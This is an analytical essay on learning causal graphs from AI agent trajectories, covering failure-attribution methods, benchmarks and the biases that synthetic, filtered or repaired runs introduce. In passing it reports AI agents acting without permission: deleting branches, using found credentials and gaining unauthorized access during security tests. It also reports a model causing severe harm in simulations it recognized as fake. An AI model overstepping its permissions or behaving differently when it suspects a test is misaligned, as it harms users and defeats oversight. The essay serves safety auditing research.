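# Can causal structure learned from simulated or augmented AI agent trajectories be trusted?

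## Causal graphs, agent logs and made data

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database and reading the results. A trajectory is the log of one run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says each step of a trajectory contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it actually takes, and the observation the environment returns. The paper argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and continue for dozens more before anything visibly breaks.

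There are few recorded cases that an auditor could use to explain why an agent sometimes acts without permission, such as by deleting a branch nobody asked it to delete or using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tests behind a feature that lets the company's coding agent run some actions without human approval. The developers had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic staff but only 52 real "overeager" actions. They also used 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, but leaking data is a different behaviour, so these attempts are not directly comparable with the 52 real actions. More serious cases are even rarer. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in 2026. It found the four incidents it already knew of, which involved seven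 runs, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, such as a sensitive form that Claude wrongly submitted on a real website, but omits much of the detail to protect the organizations involved.

Seven runs are too few to fit a statistical model, so the auditor creates more by simulation or augmentation and learns a causal graph from all of them. Researchers already build such graphs from agent logs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) covers systems that recover causal relations from execution logs to identify the agent or step responsible for a failure, and *SIRCA* (2026) builds an attribution graph anchored in a user's negative feedback. But a graph learned from simulated or augmented runs may describe the simulator or augmentation method rather than the agent.

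### A toy audit

Take an audit that records four yes/no variables for each run:

- L, long context: the text the agent has to keep in view grew past some set length.
- E, tool error: at least one tool call failed.
- S, skipped check: the agent went ahead without a permission check that its instructions require.
- H, harmful action: the run did damage.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose long contexts occur in 30% of this agent's runs and tool errors in 20%, independently of each other. The agent skips the check in 5% of runs with neither, 15% with only a long context, 20% with only a tool error, and 50% with both. It does harm in 20% of runs where it skips the check and 1% of runs where it does the check.

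The causal graph for this agent is L → S ← E together with S → H. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and one without loops is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) writes as $X_j = f_j(X_{\mathrm{Pa}(j)}, N_j)$. Here $X_{\mathrm{Pa}(j)}$ are the variable's direct causes, or parents, and $N_j$ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms. So $S = f_S(L, E, N_S)$, where $N_S$ stands for everything else that makes one run differ from the next, including the randomness in a language model's choice of words.

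*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains a causal arrow, X → Y, as a claim about experiments. With every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y will vary together if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary. Forcing a variable to a value from outside is called an intervention, written do(X = x), and it differs from observing that value. In the toy audit, harm is evidence of a skipped check, because the agent had skipped the check in 74% of the harmful runs (P(S = 1 | H = 1) = 0.74), compared with 12% of all runs. But harm doesn't cause the agent to skip the check, so if the auditor plants a harmful action in runs picked at random, the share with a skipped check stays at 12% (P(S = 1 | do(H = 1)) = 0.12).

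Most discovery methods use only observational data and infer causal structure from conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither carries any further information about the other. Harm occurs in 5.2% of the toy agent's long-context runs and 2.5% of the rest, so L and H are associated. The association disappears when the runs are split by S. Whatever the context length, harm occurs in 20% of runs where the agent skipped the check and 1% of runs where it did not. L and H are therefore conditionally independent given S, written L ⫫ H | S.

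### From independence to arrows

Two assumptions connect patterns like this one to a graph. Both come from general work on causal discovery, which was not developed with agents in mind, so applying them to agent logs is an inference.

The Markov condition holds that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. Kugler and colleagues point out that this is true by construction if a structural causal model over the chosen variables generated the data. Otherwise it is a separate assumption, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes. Assuming such a model is a substantial assumption for agents, because four flags summarize a run of perhaps forty steps. If a skipped check causes an error and the error leads the agent to skip another check, causation runs both ways between S and E, so no loop-free graph over the run-level flags describes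 that agent correctly.

Faithfulness is the converse: the data contain no independencies beyond those that the graph implies. It can fail when effects cancel. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the standard example, which fits a graded version of the audit. Let X be context length, Y the number of tool errors and Z the number of skipped checks, with

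$$Y = \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z = \beta Y - \alpha\beta X + \varepsilon_Z.$$

Longer contexts cause errors, which cause skipping, but length also reduces skipping directly. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z = \beta\varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_Z$, which does not contain context length, X. The two effects of length on skipping cancel, so the data show no association between them.

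Developers can deliberately create exact cancellation, for example by adding reminders to long runs and tuning them until long runs skip no more checks than short ones. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero, but this assumes the coefficients are chosen at random, and developers don't choose them that way. Kugler and colleagues also mention that mechanistic relationships naturally violate faithfulness, and the software around an agent is full of fixed rules. They call faithfulness untestable, so an auditor who relies on it has to argue for it from knowledge of the system.

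The basic methods also assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it. Hidden common causes violate this assumption, and *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes such violations as inevitable in real data. For example, a hard task may both lengthen the context and provoke tool errors. If the audit doesn't record difficulty, the learned graph will connect L and E. Pooling simulated and real runs can have the same effect. If simulated runs are longer and their tools fail more often, the pooled data will show an association between L and E even if neither set has one by itself.

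Even with all of these assumptions granted, independence tests leave some arrows undirected. Consider the chain A → B → C. Its distribution factorizes as

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid B).$$

Bayes' rule turns $P(A)P(B \mid A)$ into $P(B)P(A \mid B)$, and then $P(B)P(C \mid B)$ into $P(C)P(B \mid C)$. The result is

$$P(C)\,P(B \mid C)\,P(A \mid B),$$

which is the factorization for A ← B ← C. Any table of data that one graph can produce, the other can produce too, and more rows don't help. The fork A ← B → C belongs with them. All three graphs imply that A and C are dependent, that they become independent given B, and nothing more, so they form a Markov equivalence class. The collider A → B ← C is different, because there A and C are independent until one conditions on B. In the toy audit L and E are independent overall, but among runs with a skipped check, tool errors turn up in 50% of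 the short-context runs and 45% of the long-context ones.

Timestamps in a trajectory rule out some causal directions, but run-level flags discard much of that information. Suppose the independence tests for a different agent return L – E – S. Long contexts might cause malformed tool calls, which lead to skipped checks (L → E → S). Or tool errors might cause both skipped checks and retries that lengthen the context (L ← E → S). The tests give the same results in both cases, but shortening the context prevents skipped checks only in the first.

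### How the algorithms search

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with every pair of variables connected. It uses independence tests to delete an edge whenever it finds a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the pair independent. Glymour and colleagues demonstrate it on a graph with the same shape as the toy audit. Of the six possible edges, PC first deletes L – E, because L and E are independent without conditioning on any other variable. It then deletes L – H and E – H, because S separates each pair. That leaves L – S, E – S and S – H. Since separating L and E did not require conditioning on S, S must be a collider, which gives L → S ← E. The last edge must then be S → H, because H → S would create another collider, which the tests have already ruled out. PC recovers the whole graph here partly because of the graph's shape. Without E in the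 table, it would leave L – S – H with no arrows.

In practice, independence tests also give wrong results. Averin and colleagues trace how one missed dependence removes a true edge and then leads to wrong orientations for neighbouring edges. The toy agent does harm in about 33 runs per thousand, which leaves few harmful runs to split by context length and skipped check. This scarcity is a large part of why adding extra failures is so tempting. FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC, drops the assumption of no hidden common causes, but its output is less definite, with some edge ends marked by a circle for "undetermined".

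Score search treats finding the causal graph as model selection. Greedy equivalence search, or GES, gives each candidate graph a score, typically the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty for each parameter. It starts with an empty graph, adds whichever edge improves the score most, then deletes edges for as long as that improves the score. *A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) reports that GES generally gives more stable estimates than PC on Gaussian data. GES searches over equivalence classes, so it leaves the same edges undirected as PC does. Every row also counts equally towards the likelihood, so if an auditor pools 52 real records with 1,000 generated ones, the generated records together carry about nineteen times as much weight as the real ones.

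NOTEARS, published in 2018, is the best-known example of continuous optimization. It puts the strength of every possible arrow into a matrix W and, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, summarize it, minimizes the squared prediction error

$$\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W \rVert^2$$

subject to the constraint that W contains no loops. A smooth function of W expresses that constraint, so ordinary numerical optimizers can adjust all the arrows at once instead of stepping from graph to graph. The output is a single graph with every arrow directed, which looks more informative than what PC or GES returns. The extra directions have to come from somewhere, however, and squared error depends on the units of measurement, so they may reflect varsortability, the degree to which variance rises from cause to effect.

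### Ways of making runs

In a simulation, a real agent acts in artificial surroundings. To study its four incidents further, Anthropic had an automated auditor built on a language model construct a fake internet around the agent and write the messages of the people in it. Fault injection breaks something on purpose, for instance by making a tool time out. The resulting failures are called injected failures, as opposed to the natural failures an agent produces unaided. Huo and colleagues name two recent efforts for agents. ReliabilityBench injects infrastructure faults into single-agent systems, and MAS-FIRE defines a taxonomy of faults for multi-agent systems.

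A language model can also write a whole trajectory without any agent running. Other trajectories combine real and generated material. Anthropic cut real incident transcripts at a chosen point, edited the evidence shown to the model and let it continue. In some experiments, a second model made up the tool outputs. The company cautions that its edits and simulated responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original environments, and that a model resumed midway may just be continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript.

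Filtering, which keeps some records and discards the rest, affects real data as much as made data. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those occurred mostly in long runs, where people stop reading closely, the filter has already changed the relation between L and H.

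Constraint repair edits a record until it satisfies stated rules. Suppose the toy audit has a rule that harm never occurs without a skipped check, and a repair script enforces it by setting S to "yes" in every harmful run. The agent's true rates of harm were 20% with a skipped check and 1% without, but in the repaired table they are 25% and zero. Every row now looks plausible, and the permission check appears to prevent harm every time it is run.

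### What the graph is a graph of

With runs like these in the table, a learned graph has three possible objects, and the auditor wants only the last of them.

A learned causal graph may describe the generator, which is whatever made the data, such as a simulator, fault injector, language model, filter or repair rule. If the fault injector breaks tools only in long runs, L and E are dependent in the data, and an algorithm that draws L → E has made no statistical error. The arrow correctly describes the injector, but it is a generator artifact when read as a claim about the agent.

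A causal graph learned from simulated trajectories may describe the agent inside the simulator, or it may describe the agent in deployment, with real users, real tools and whatever mix of tasks arrives. Inside the simulator, the arrows can be fully causal, and interventions there will confirm them, but they may hold only because the agent can detect that it is in a simulator.

Anthropic's simulated replication of its own incidents shows why harm rates measured in simulation may not carry over to deployment. Across 150 runs of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would give, because the automated auditor that generates the situations actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had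 also expressed some belief, correctly, that the situation was fake, so the 82% describes an agent that had at least partly recognized the simulation. Anthropic also says it doesn't know how often the triggering conditions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorization, arise in deployment.

Running the scenario another ten thousand times would narrow the error bars on the 82% but resolve none of those doubts. The toy auditor has the same problem with L → S. More runs from the same simulator will make the arrow seem more certain, but shortening contexts in production will only help if the arrow holds for the deployed agent.

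## How causal graphs are built from agent trajectories

The toy audit uses one row per run to find what leads the agent to skip checks in general. In most published methods for agents, the graph's nodes are instead the steps of a single failed run, and the goal is to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. An arrow in such a graph means that one step caused another in that run, whereas "long contexts cause skipped checks" is a claim about runs in general.

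In the toy example, a long context raises the rate of skipped checks after a tool error from 20% to 50%. If a long context never prevents a skip, it made the difference in (0.50 − 0.20)/0.50 = 60% of the runs that had a long context, a tool error and a skipped check. In the other 40%, the agent would have skipped the check even with a short context. The arrow L → S, from long context to skipped check, is therefore correct for the agent in general but wrong for 40% of those failures. An auditor who wants general mechanisms has to combine many single-run graphs, which only helps if the arrows in each graph are correct.

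### The benchmark behind most of the results

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark on which most of these methods report results. It contains 184 runs with naturally occurring failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. An algorithm assembled the team of agents for most of the runs. The rest come from Magentic-One, a hand-built general-purpose system, and are usually much longer.

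Each label names one agent and one step, the "decisive error", which Zhang and colleagues define by an intervention. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the trajectory after someone replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one. The step is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

and if several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label. The definition also adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". This is generous, because almost any early mistake will look decisive if the correction extends to everything after it.

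Three experts produced the labels by reading the logs for about 84 hours, without running these interventions. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, then talked until they agreed. The labels are therefore careful human judgements about what would have happened. They include no causal arrows, so the benchmark can score a graph only by the step it identifies.

### Arrows from statistical tests

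The closest relative of the PC algorithm in this field is CDC-MAS, which Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use to find the critical step of a failed run. It works in four stages:

1. It turns each step into numerical features, covering technical complexity, interaction between agents, timing and the semantic quality of the output. A neural network also condenses the task, the configuration and the run's dynamics into a context vector, which is meant to stand in for influences on the whole run, such as task difficulty.
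2. It runs conditional independence tests, given the context vector, to build a skeleton of possible dependencies over time.
3. It turns the undirected edges into arrows, using the context vector as a proxy for hidden common causes.
4. It ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. For each path leading from a step, it multiplies local regression coefficients along the path, adjusts for context, and then adds up the paths.

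A simulated "optimal" version of each candidate step then adjusts the ranking.

The second stage is causal discovery in the ordinary sense. Each arrow begins as a dependence that survived a test, and new data could remove it. The third stage is less clear because the main text gives no rule for deciding which end of a true edge is the cause. Knowing about a common cause helps to delete a false edge, but it doesn't by itself show the direction of a true one.

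Ma and colleagues also state a theorem that CDC-MAS recovers the true causal structure in the limit of unlimited data, given the causal Markov property, faithfulness and "contextual sufficiency". The first two assumptions alone would give only a Markov equivalence class, so the remaining edge directions have to come from time order or the context vector. Contextual sufficiency presumably means that the vector captures every common cause of the steps. That is a strong assumption, because the paper's examples of hidden common causes include fluctuations in external services that the log doesn't record. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, but many of the runs have only five to ten steps. If the runs come from a simulator, the "true causal structure" in the theorem includes the simulator's causal structure.

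A separate module names the agent at fault, and the directions of its arrows don't come from data at all. It first draws the data flow, with an edge from $v_i$ to $v_j$ when the output of $v_i$ forms part of the input of $v_j$. It then applies a "performance causal inversion":

$$E_{\text{causal}} = \{(v_j, v_i) : (v_i, v_j) \in E_{\text{data}}\}.$$

This definition reverses every arrow, but the accompanying explanation supports the original direction. In the explanation, a data-collection agent A passes bad data to an analysis agent B, and A's poor performance is the root cause of B's failure. The causal arrow is then A → B, the same direction as the data, whereas the definition gives B → A. The module's structural equation also supports A → B, because it makes each agent's performance depend on the quality of the input from its parents. In the inverted graph, an agent's parents are the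 agents that receive its output.

Perhaps the reversed graph only serves to trace a failure back to its source, in which case the reversal does no harm. But if its arrows are read as causal, they imply that repairing B would improve work that A had already finished. No data could correct this, because the definition fixes every direction in advance. Removing the inversion lowers step accuracy from 36.2% to 28.1%, so the scoring evidently works better with the reversed graph, but that isn't evidence that causes run in that direction.

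The causal framework's 36.2% accuracy is for the algorithm-assembled teams, where the best competing method reached 25.5%. On the Magentic-One runs, the framework reached 18.2% and the best competing method 7.0%. But GPT-4o, when given the whole log, was better than the framework at naming the agent at fault in the algorithm-assembled teams (54.3% against 48.5%). Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the benchmark for testing, or about 18 runs. If the accuracies come from that portion, a single run changes them by at least five percentage points.

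### Arrows drawn by a language model

Other methods give the log to a language model and ask it for the graph. Of these, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit criteria. It draws an arrow from step p to step q only if p comes first, q would not have happened without p, and p would plausibly be enough to bring q about. *DCFA* writes the last two conditions in the notation of interventions, as $do(\neg\tau_p)$ and $do(\tau_p)$, but a language model answers yes or no to each by reading the log, without any intervention. The paper calls its graphs "causal-inspired" and disclaims formal causal inference. Each arrow records a language model's answer to a counterfactual question. Re-running the system without step p could show that answer to be wrong, but *DCFA* does not do this when it builds the graph.

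An appendix to the DCFA paper shows that six models drew quite different numbers of arrows for the same logs. For the Magentic-One runs, which average 51.6 steps, the mean ranged from 46.4 arrows with DeepSeek-R1-32B to 68.9 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. For the short runs, it ranged from 7.9 to 10.1. Wang and colleagues read large deviations from the six-model average of 56.6 as a sign of low quality, but that average isn't known to be correct. Their accuracy figures also give this reading little support. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which drew the fewest arrows, found the labelled step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs. Gemini-2.5-pro, whose 56.4 arrows are almost exactly average, found it in 19.0%, which is one run fewer. Even graphs with the same number of arrows could differ, because a 52-step run has 1,326 pairs of steps that an arrow could join.

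A prompt can also restrict in advance which arrows are possible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides a run into subtasks and draws arrows at three levels: between subtasks, between agents within a subtask, and between steps that pass data. Its prompt limits subtask arrows to consecutive subtasks. If an agent drops a requirement in the first subtask and this does no damage until the fourth, CHIEF can represent the link at the subtask level only as a chain through the second and third. A step-level arrow could connect the error to the damage directly, but only if the model finds data that passes between the two steps.

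In CHIEF's main setting, the model also sees the correct answer to the task, which makes it easier to construct a neat explanation of the failure. Without the answer, step accuracy falls from 52.0% to 45.6% on the algorithm-assembled teams and stays at 29.3% on the Magentic-One runs. CHIEF gives each subtask or agent arrow a pattern that links a possible upstream fault to a visible downstream anomaly. These patterns are useful guides to what to look for, but the same model writes them and later judges whether they fit. The CHIEF paper lists hallucinated edges among the method's risks.

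CEG-Agent (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Anomalies to Failures*) adds more structure by separating anomalies (odd but harmless behaviour) from errors and from the final failure. It connects errors with arrows for causing, amplifying and contributing. A valid graph must give every error a path to a failure. This makes the graphs readable, but an arrow into the failure may exist because the format requires one. An error that made no difference cannot be included unless the model reclassifies it as an anomaly.

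To test CEG-Agent, Yang and colleagues built CEG-Bench, which does label arrows. They started with 150 failed runs of the model GLM-4.6 on web research, customer service and coding tasks. Claude Code drafted a graph for each run and revised it using a report from a separate diagnostic tool. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then criticized and edited the graph until neither objected. The benchmark keeps the 100 runs on which they agreed, 15 of which have empty graphs. This filtering should worry an auditor, because the runs whose causes the two models dispute are probably the hard ones.

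Eight human experts then annotated the same 100 runs. Under a loose comparison that allows for similar wording, the agents' graphs scored 71.5 out of 100 against the human ones. Under exact matching, they scored 52.4 for errors and only 20.1 for the arrows between errors. The arrow score is lower partly because an arrow can match only if the errors at both ends match, and annotators who share 52% of their errors would share roughly 27% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which errors occurred rather than which caused which. The reference arrows are still very uncertain, and CEG-Agent's best version scored 2.0 on them.

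The labels may also favour the model that drafted them. On exact matching against the agents' graphs, CEG-Agent scores 20.5 overall when it runs on Claude and 16.9 on GPT-5.5, but against the human graphs it scores 22.6 and 22.4. The gap between the models barely changes on the loose comparison, where Claude is about five points ahead against both sets of graphs.

Testing language models' arrows against a graph known to be correct requires data other than agent logs. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave language models data from known linear structural causal models and a limited budget of interventions. A version of the PC algorithm scored 42.7% on directed arrows (an F1 score, which balances missed arrows against false ones). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% of a randomly drawn graph. The language models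 tended to assert too many arrows, and PC too few. These results may not carry over to agent logs, because the setting suits PC and a log written in words gives a language model much more information than a table of numbers. They do show that a language model can produce a confident graph that contains little causal information.

### Arrows fixed by rule

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) builds its graph from fixed rules, without statistical discovery, although *Beyond Individual Intelligence* groups it with CDC-MAS as a method that recovers causal structure from logs. It joins two steps if the same agent took them consecutively, if one sent a message that the other received, or if one produced data that the other used. These rules take little computation, and a developer can check whether a message arrived or a variable was read. If not, the arrow is wrong as a record of execution.

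Such an arrow shows only that influence was possible, since an agent can receive a message and ignore it. Missing arrows are riskier because they rule out direct influence. If the only path from an agent's first step to its third runs through the second, the graph implies that the first step affects the third only through the second. But a language-model agent usually rereads its earlier context before every action, so the first step can influence the third directly. Leaving out that arrow does little harm when the goal is to list everything upstream of a failure, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether correcting the second step would block the influence of the first.

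AgentTrace follows the graph back up to ten links from the step where the error appears, then ranks the steps it reaches by a weighted score. Features of a step's position have a weight of 0.70, the graph's connectivity has 0.20, and wording, message flow and stated confidence share the remaining 0.10. The top-ranked step was the true cause in 94.9% of 550 test scenarios, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4. Position features alone reached 87.3%, and connectivity alone 34.5%.

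The 550 scenarios are all synthetic. For each one, Wang used templates from ten domains to generate a correct trace of 8 to 15 steps, planted one fault in it, and carried the fault's effects forward to later steps. Wang put 60% of the faults in steps 2 or 3, 30% in steps 4 to 6, and 10% in step 7 or later, then tuned the weights on 50 further scenarios. A high weight on position could easily reflect where Wang put the faults.

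The placement of the faults can't fully explain AgentTrace's accuracy, though. Always blaming the same step would succeed at most 60% of the time, even if every early fault were at one step, and AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the late faults. Some other regularity must also contribute, perhaps a typical distance between the fault and the point where the error appears.

The published formula makes the 87.3% harder to explain. Two of the four position features are a step's position and one minus that position. After rescaling, they add up to the same total for every step, so they can't affect the ranking. The other two, distance from the error and depth in the graph, also add up to a constant when a run forms a single chain. If the software follows the formula, any difference between candidates comes from where the graph branches, and the scenario templates shaped those branches too.

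Wang argues that the dominance of position isn't solely an artifact of the benchmark, because early planning decisions in deployed systems constrain everything after them. That may well be true, but the scenarios can't support the claim, because their author chose how often faults came early. A fairer test would spread the faults evenly over the steps and vary the delay before the error appears, or use real failures. Wang leaves validation on production traces to future work.

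### The right step from the wrong graph

A ten-step trajectory has $2^{45}$ possible graphs, or about 35 trillion, even if every arrow points forward in time. A Who&When label identifies one of the ten steps, so a huge number of graphs will lead to the right step, and most of them must be wrong.

The table gives the share of Who&When runs in which each method found the labelled step. The figures for FAMAS come from the CHIEF paper. FAMAS replays a task many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs, without using a causal graph. The methods use different language models, so small gaps between rows mean little.

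| Method | Source of the arrows | Algorithm-assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC-MAS framework | Statistical tests and a stipulated reversal | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| CHIEF | Language model | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| DCFA (with DeepSeek-R1-671B) | Language model | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| FAMAS | No graph | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Random choice | No graph | 19.1% | 4.2% |

On the long Magentic-One runs, the method without a graph performs much better. CHIEF's ablation also suggests that its graph contributes only part of the gain. On the algorithm-assembled teams, step accuracy is 13.5% for a model that reads the plain log, 24.6% with the graph added, and 52.0% with CHIEF's search and screening procedures added too. On the Magentic-One runs, adding the graph alone lowered the model's accuracy in naming the responsible agent from 50.0% to 37.9%. Wang and colleagues did not test the two procedures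 without the graph, so the graph's share of the final result is unknown.

In one case from the DCFA paper, two different graphs led to the same correct answer. Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 each graphed a 15-step run about a puzzle in the programming language Unlambda, and they drew different arrows between steps 9 and 12. Gemini's graph first led to step 9, while GPT-5's led to step 12, where an agent made up the missing facts. After a further round of refinement, the method settled on step 12 with Gemini's graph too. Wang and colleagues count this as robustness, and they are right about finding the step, but an auditor who wanted to know how the failure spread would still have two incompatible accounts.

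Repair experiments offer better evidence than accuracy because they test whether changing a run changes its outcome. Ma and colleagues took 50 failed runs, had GPT-4o produce a fix from the causal diagnosis, and restarted each task at the repaired step. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no correction. The "22.4%" gain in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the repaired and uncorrected runs. The diagnosis contained useful information, but a comparison with random changes doesn't show that the causal graph supplied it. Testing that would require a comparison with fixes based on a language model's diagnosis from the plain log. The test portion of the benchmark has only about 18 runs, so most of the 50 must have come from the portions meant for training and tuning.

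Yang and colleagues tried something similar by giving agents a second attempt with hints from the causal error graph. On the 36 customer-service tasks, agents given only a generic request to try again succeeded 77.8% of the time. Success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction helped, unless we know how often agents succeed on a retry without one. Naming the failure raised the rate to 91.7%. The hint that relied most on the graph's arrows, a list of the errors the graph marked as most worth repairing, gave 83.3%. On 29 web research tasks, that list led to five successes, compared with two for the generic retry. On 35 coding tasks, it led to three, compared with five. The samples are small, and Yang and colleagues call the results directional.

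*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one model to build a graph, another to criticize it, and a third to navigate the log with it. The paper describes the graph as an interface, and for that purpose it is reasonable to measure how accurately the system identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure. That accuracy isn't enough to justify changing a deployed agent because of an arrow in the graph.

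No published study appears to have scored a graph learned from simulated or augmented failure trajectories against a known mechanism. *CAMO* (2026) comes closest. It scores causal structure recovered from a simulated delivery platform full of language-model agents, but it explains the behaviour of the whole platform, not why an agent failed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses simulated agents with a fully known causal model, but it assumes the graph and infers only the agents' hidden preferences and beliefs. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score correct predictions separately from correctly recovered mechanisms, a distinction that failure attribution needs, but the mechanism is that of an imaginary laboratory which the agent investigates. A simple first test for agent failures could involve programming an agent to skip checks at known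 rates, running it in a simulator with known quirks, and counting how many arrows in the recovered graph reflect the agent's behaviour and how many reflect the simulator's quirks.

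## What theory says a generator can add to the data

Arithmetic is enough to show how some of a simulator's quirks change the data. For example, suppose A is whether an agent used a credential it happened to find during a run, and B is whether it deleted a branch nobody asked it to delete. Even if A and B are independent in this agent, mixing in synthetic runs, discarding some runs or repairing others can make them dependent in the resulting table. This arithmetic applies to any table, including one made from agent logs. The theorems about what an algorithm can then recover come from general causal discovery, not from work on agents.

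### Mixing real and synthetic runs

Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of real runs, and a generator prompted to produce misbehaviour produces each in 90% of its runs. A and B are independent within each source. If the auditor pools equal numbers of real and synthetic runs, 41% of the pooled runs have both (half of 81% plus half of 1%), compared with the 25% expected under independence. B occurs in 82% of the pooled runs with A and 18% of those without it.

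The size of the effect depends on the synthetic share, λ. Let D be the source of a run. The covariance of A and B splits into a part within the sources and a part between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid D)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[A \mid D],\, E[B \mid D]).$$

The first part is zero here. In the second, both averages jump by 0.8 when D switches from real to synthetic, and D itself has variance λ(1−λ), which gives

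$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \lambda(1-\lambda)(0.8)^2.$$

At λ = ½, the covariance is 0.16. A and B each have a variance of 0.25 in the pooled data, so their correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

The source, D, is an unrecorded common cause of A and B (A ← D → B). Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020) formalize this in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*. They place the sources' causal graphs side by side and add a node for the source, with an arrow to every variable that responds differently to its direct causes in different sources. Two variables that are separated in every source's graph stay independent in the pooled data if at least one of them is also separated from the source node.

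The two factors of 0.8 in the formula are the gaps between the sources in the rates of A and B, so the false association vanishes if either gap is zero. A generator that got the credential rate right could therefore get the branch rate badly wrong without linking the two. In a table with twenty mutually independent columns, at least nineteen would have to match to avoid every false association. If the generator exaggerates one behaviour and understates another, the false association is negative, so one failure appears to protect against the other. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives a similar condition for pooling ordinary data with data from interventions, as an auditor does when adding runs with injected faults.

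FCI is the natural algorithm to try when nobody recorded the source, since it allows for hidden common causes. Saeed and colleagues prove that it returns a "union" of the sources' graphs, provided that faithfulness holds and one causal ordering of the variables fits every source. The union can help identify variables that behave differently between sources, but it doesn't show which source an arrow came from. The ordering condition fails if, for example, retries lengthen the context in real runs, while long contexts in the simulator make tools fail and so cause retries. *Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (2019) contains a mixture for which FCI infers a false collider and so rules out an influence present in the combined graph.

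Some false links survive every independence test. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz et al., 2024) studies "emergent" pairs, which are not joined in any source's graph but stay dependent in the pooled data whatever one conditions on. A and B are such a pair if the table has no column for the source. Distinguishing an emergent pair from a true edge requires an intervention. If someone sets A by coin flip in every run, real and synthetic, A no longer depends on the source and its association with B disappears. In harder cases, setting one variable isn't enough. The paper shows that, to settle which arrows into a variable are real, an experimenter may have to set several variables in the same experiment, one more than the number of direct causes that variable has across all the sources.

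### Discarding runs

Suppose instead that there are no synthetic runs and that A and B each occur in half of the agent's runs, still independently. The four combinations (both, only A, only B and neither) are then equally common. The dataset's format allows only one type of failure per run, so a script rejects every run that has both. The other three combinations remain equally common, so A and B each occur in a third of the remaining runs and never together. Their covariance is 0 − 1/9 and each variance is 2/9, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

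The filter has conditioned on a common effect of the two behaviours, A and B. Let K record whether the script keeps a run. Both behaviours influence K, so K is a collider (A → K ← B), and every row of the finished table has K = 1. *Towards Characterising Bayesian Network Models Under Selection* (Armen and Evans, 2018) repeats a standard example of this selection bias. A college admits people who have either high grades or musical talent. Even if grades and musical talent are unrelated in the population, they are negatively correlated among the college's students, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent.

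Agent datasets often apply the same admission rule by including only failed runs. If two independent faults each occur in 10% of runs, and either one makes a run fail but nothing else does, then 19% of runs fail. Each fault appears in 53% of the failures and both appear in 5%, so among failed runs the faults have a correlation of −0.9. Selecting only failures creates this correlation even when none of the data is synthetic. A benchmark of natural failures such as Who&When selects runs this way, so anyone who learned a graph across its runs would have to allow for the effect.

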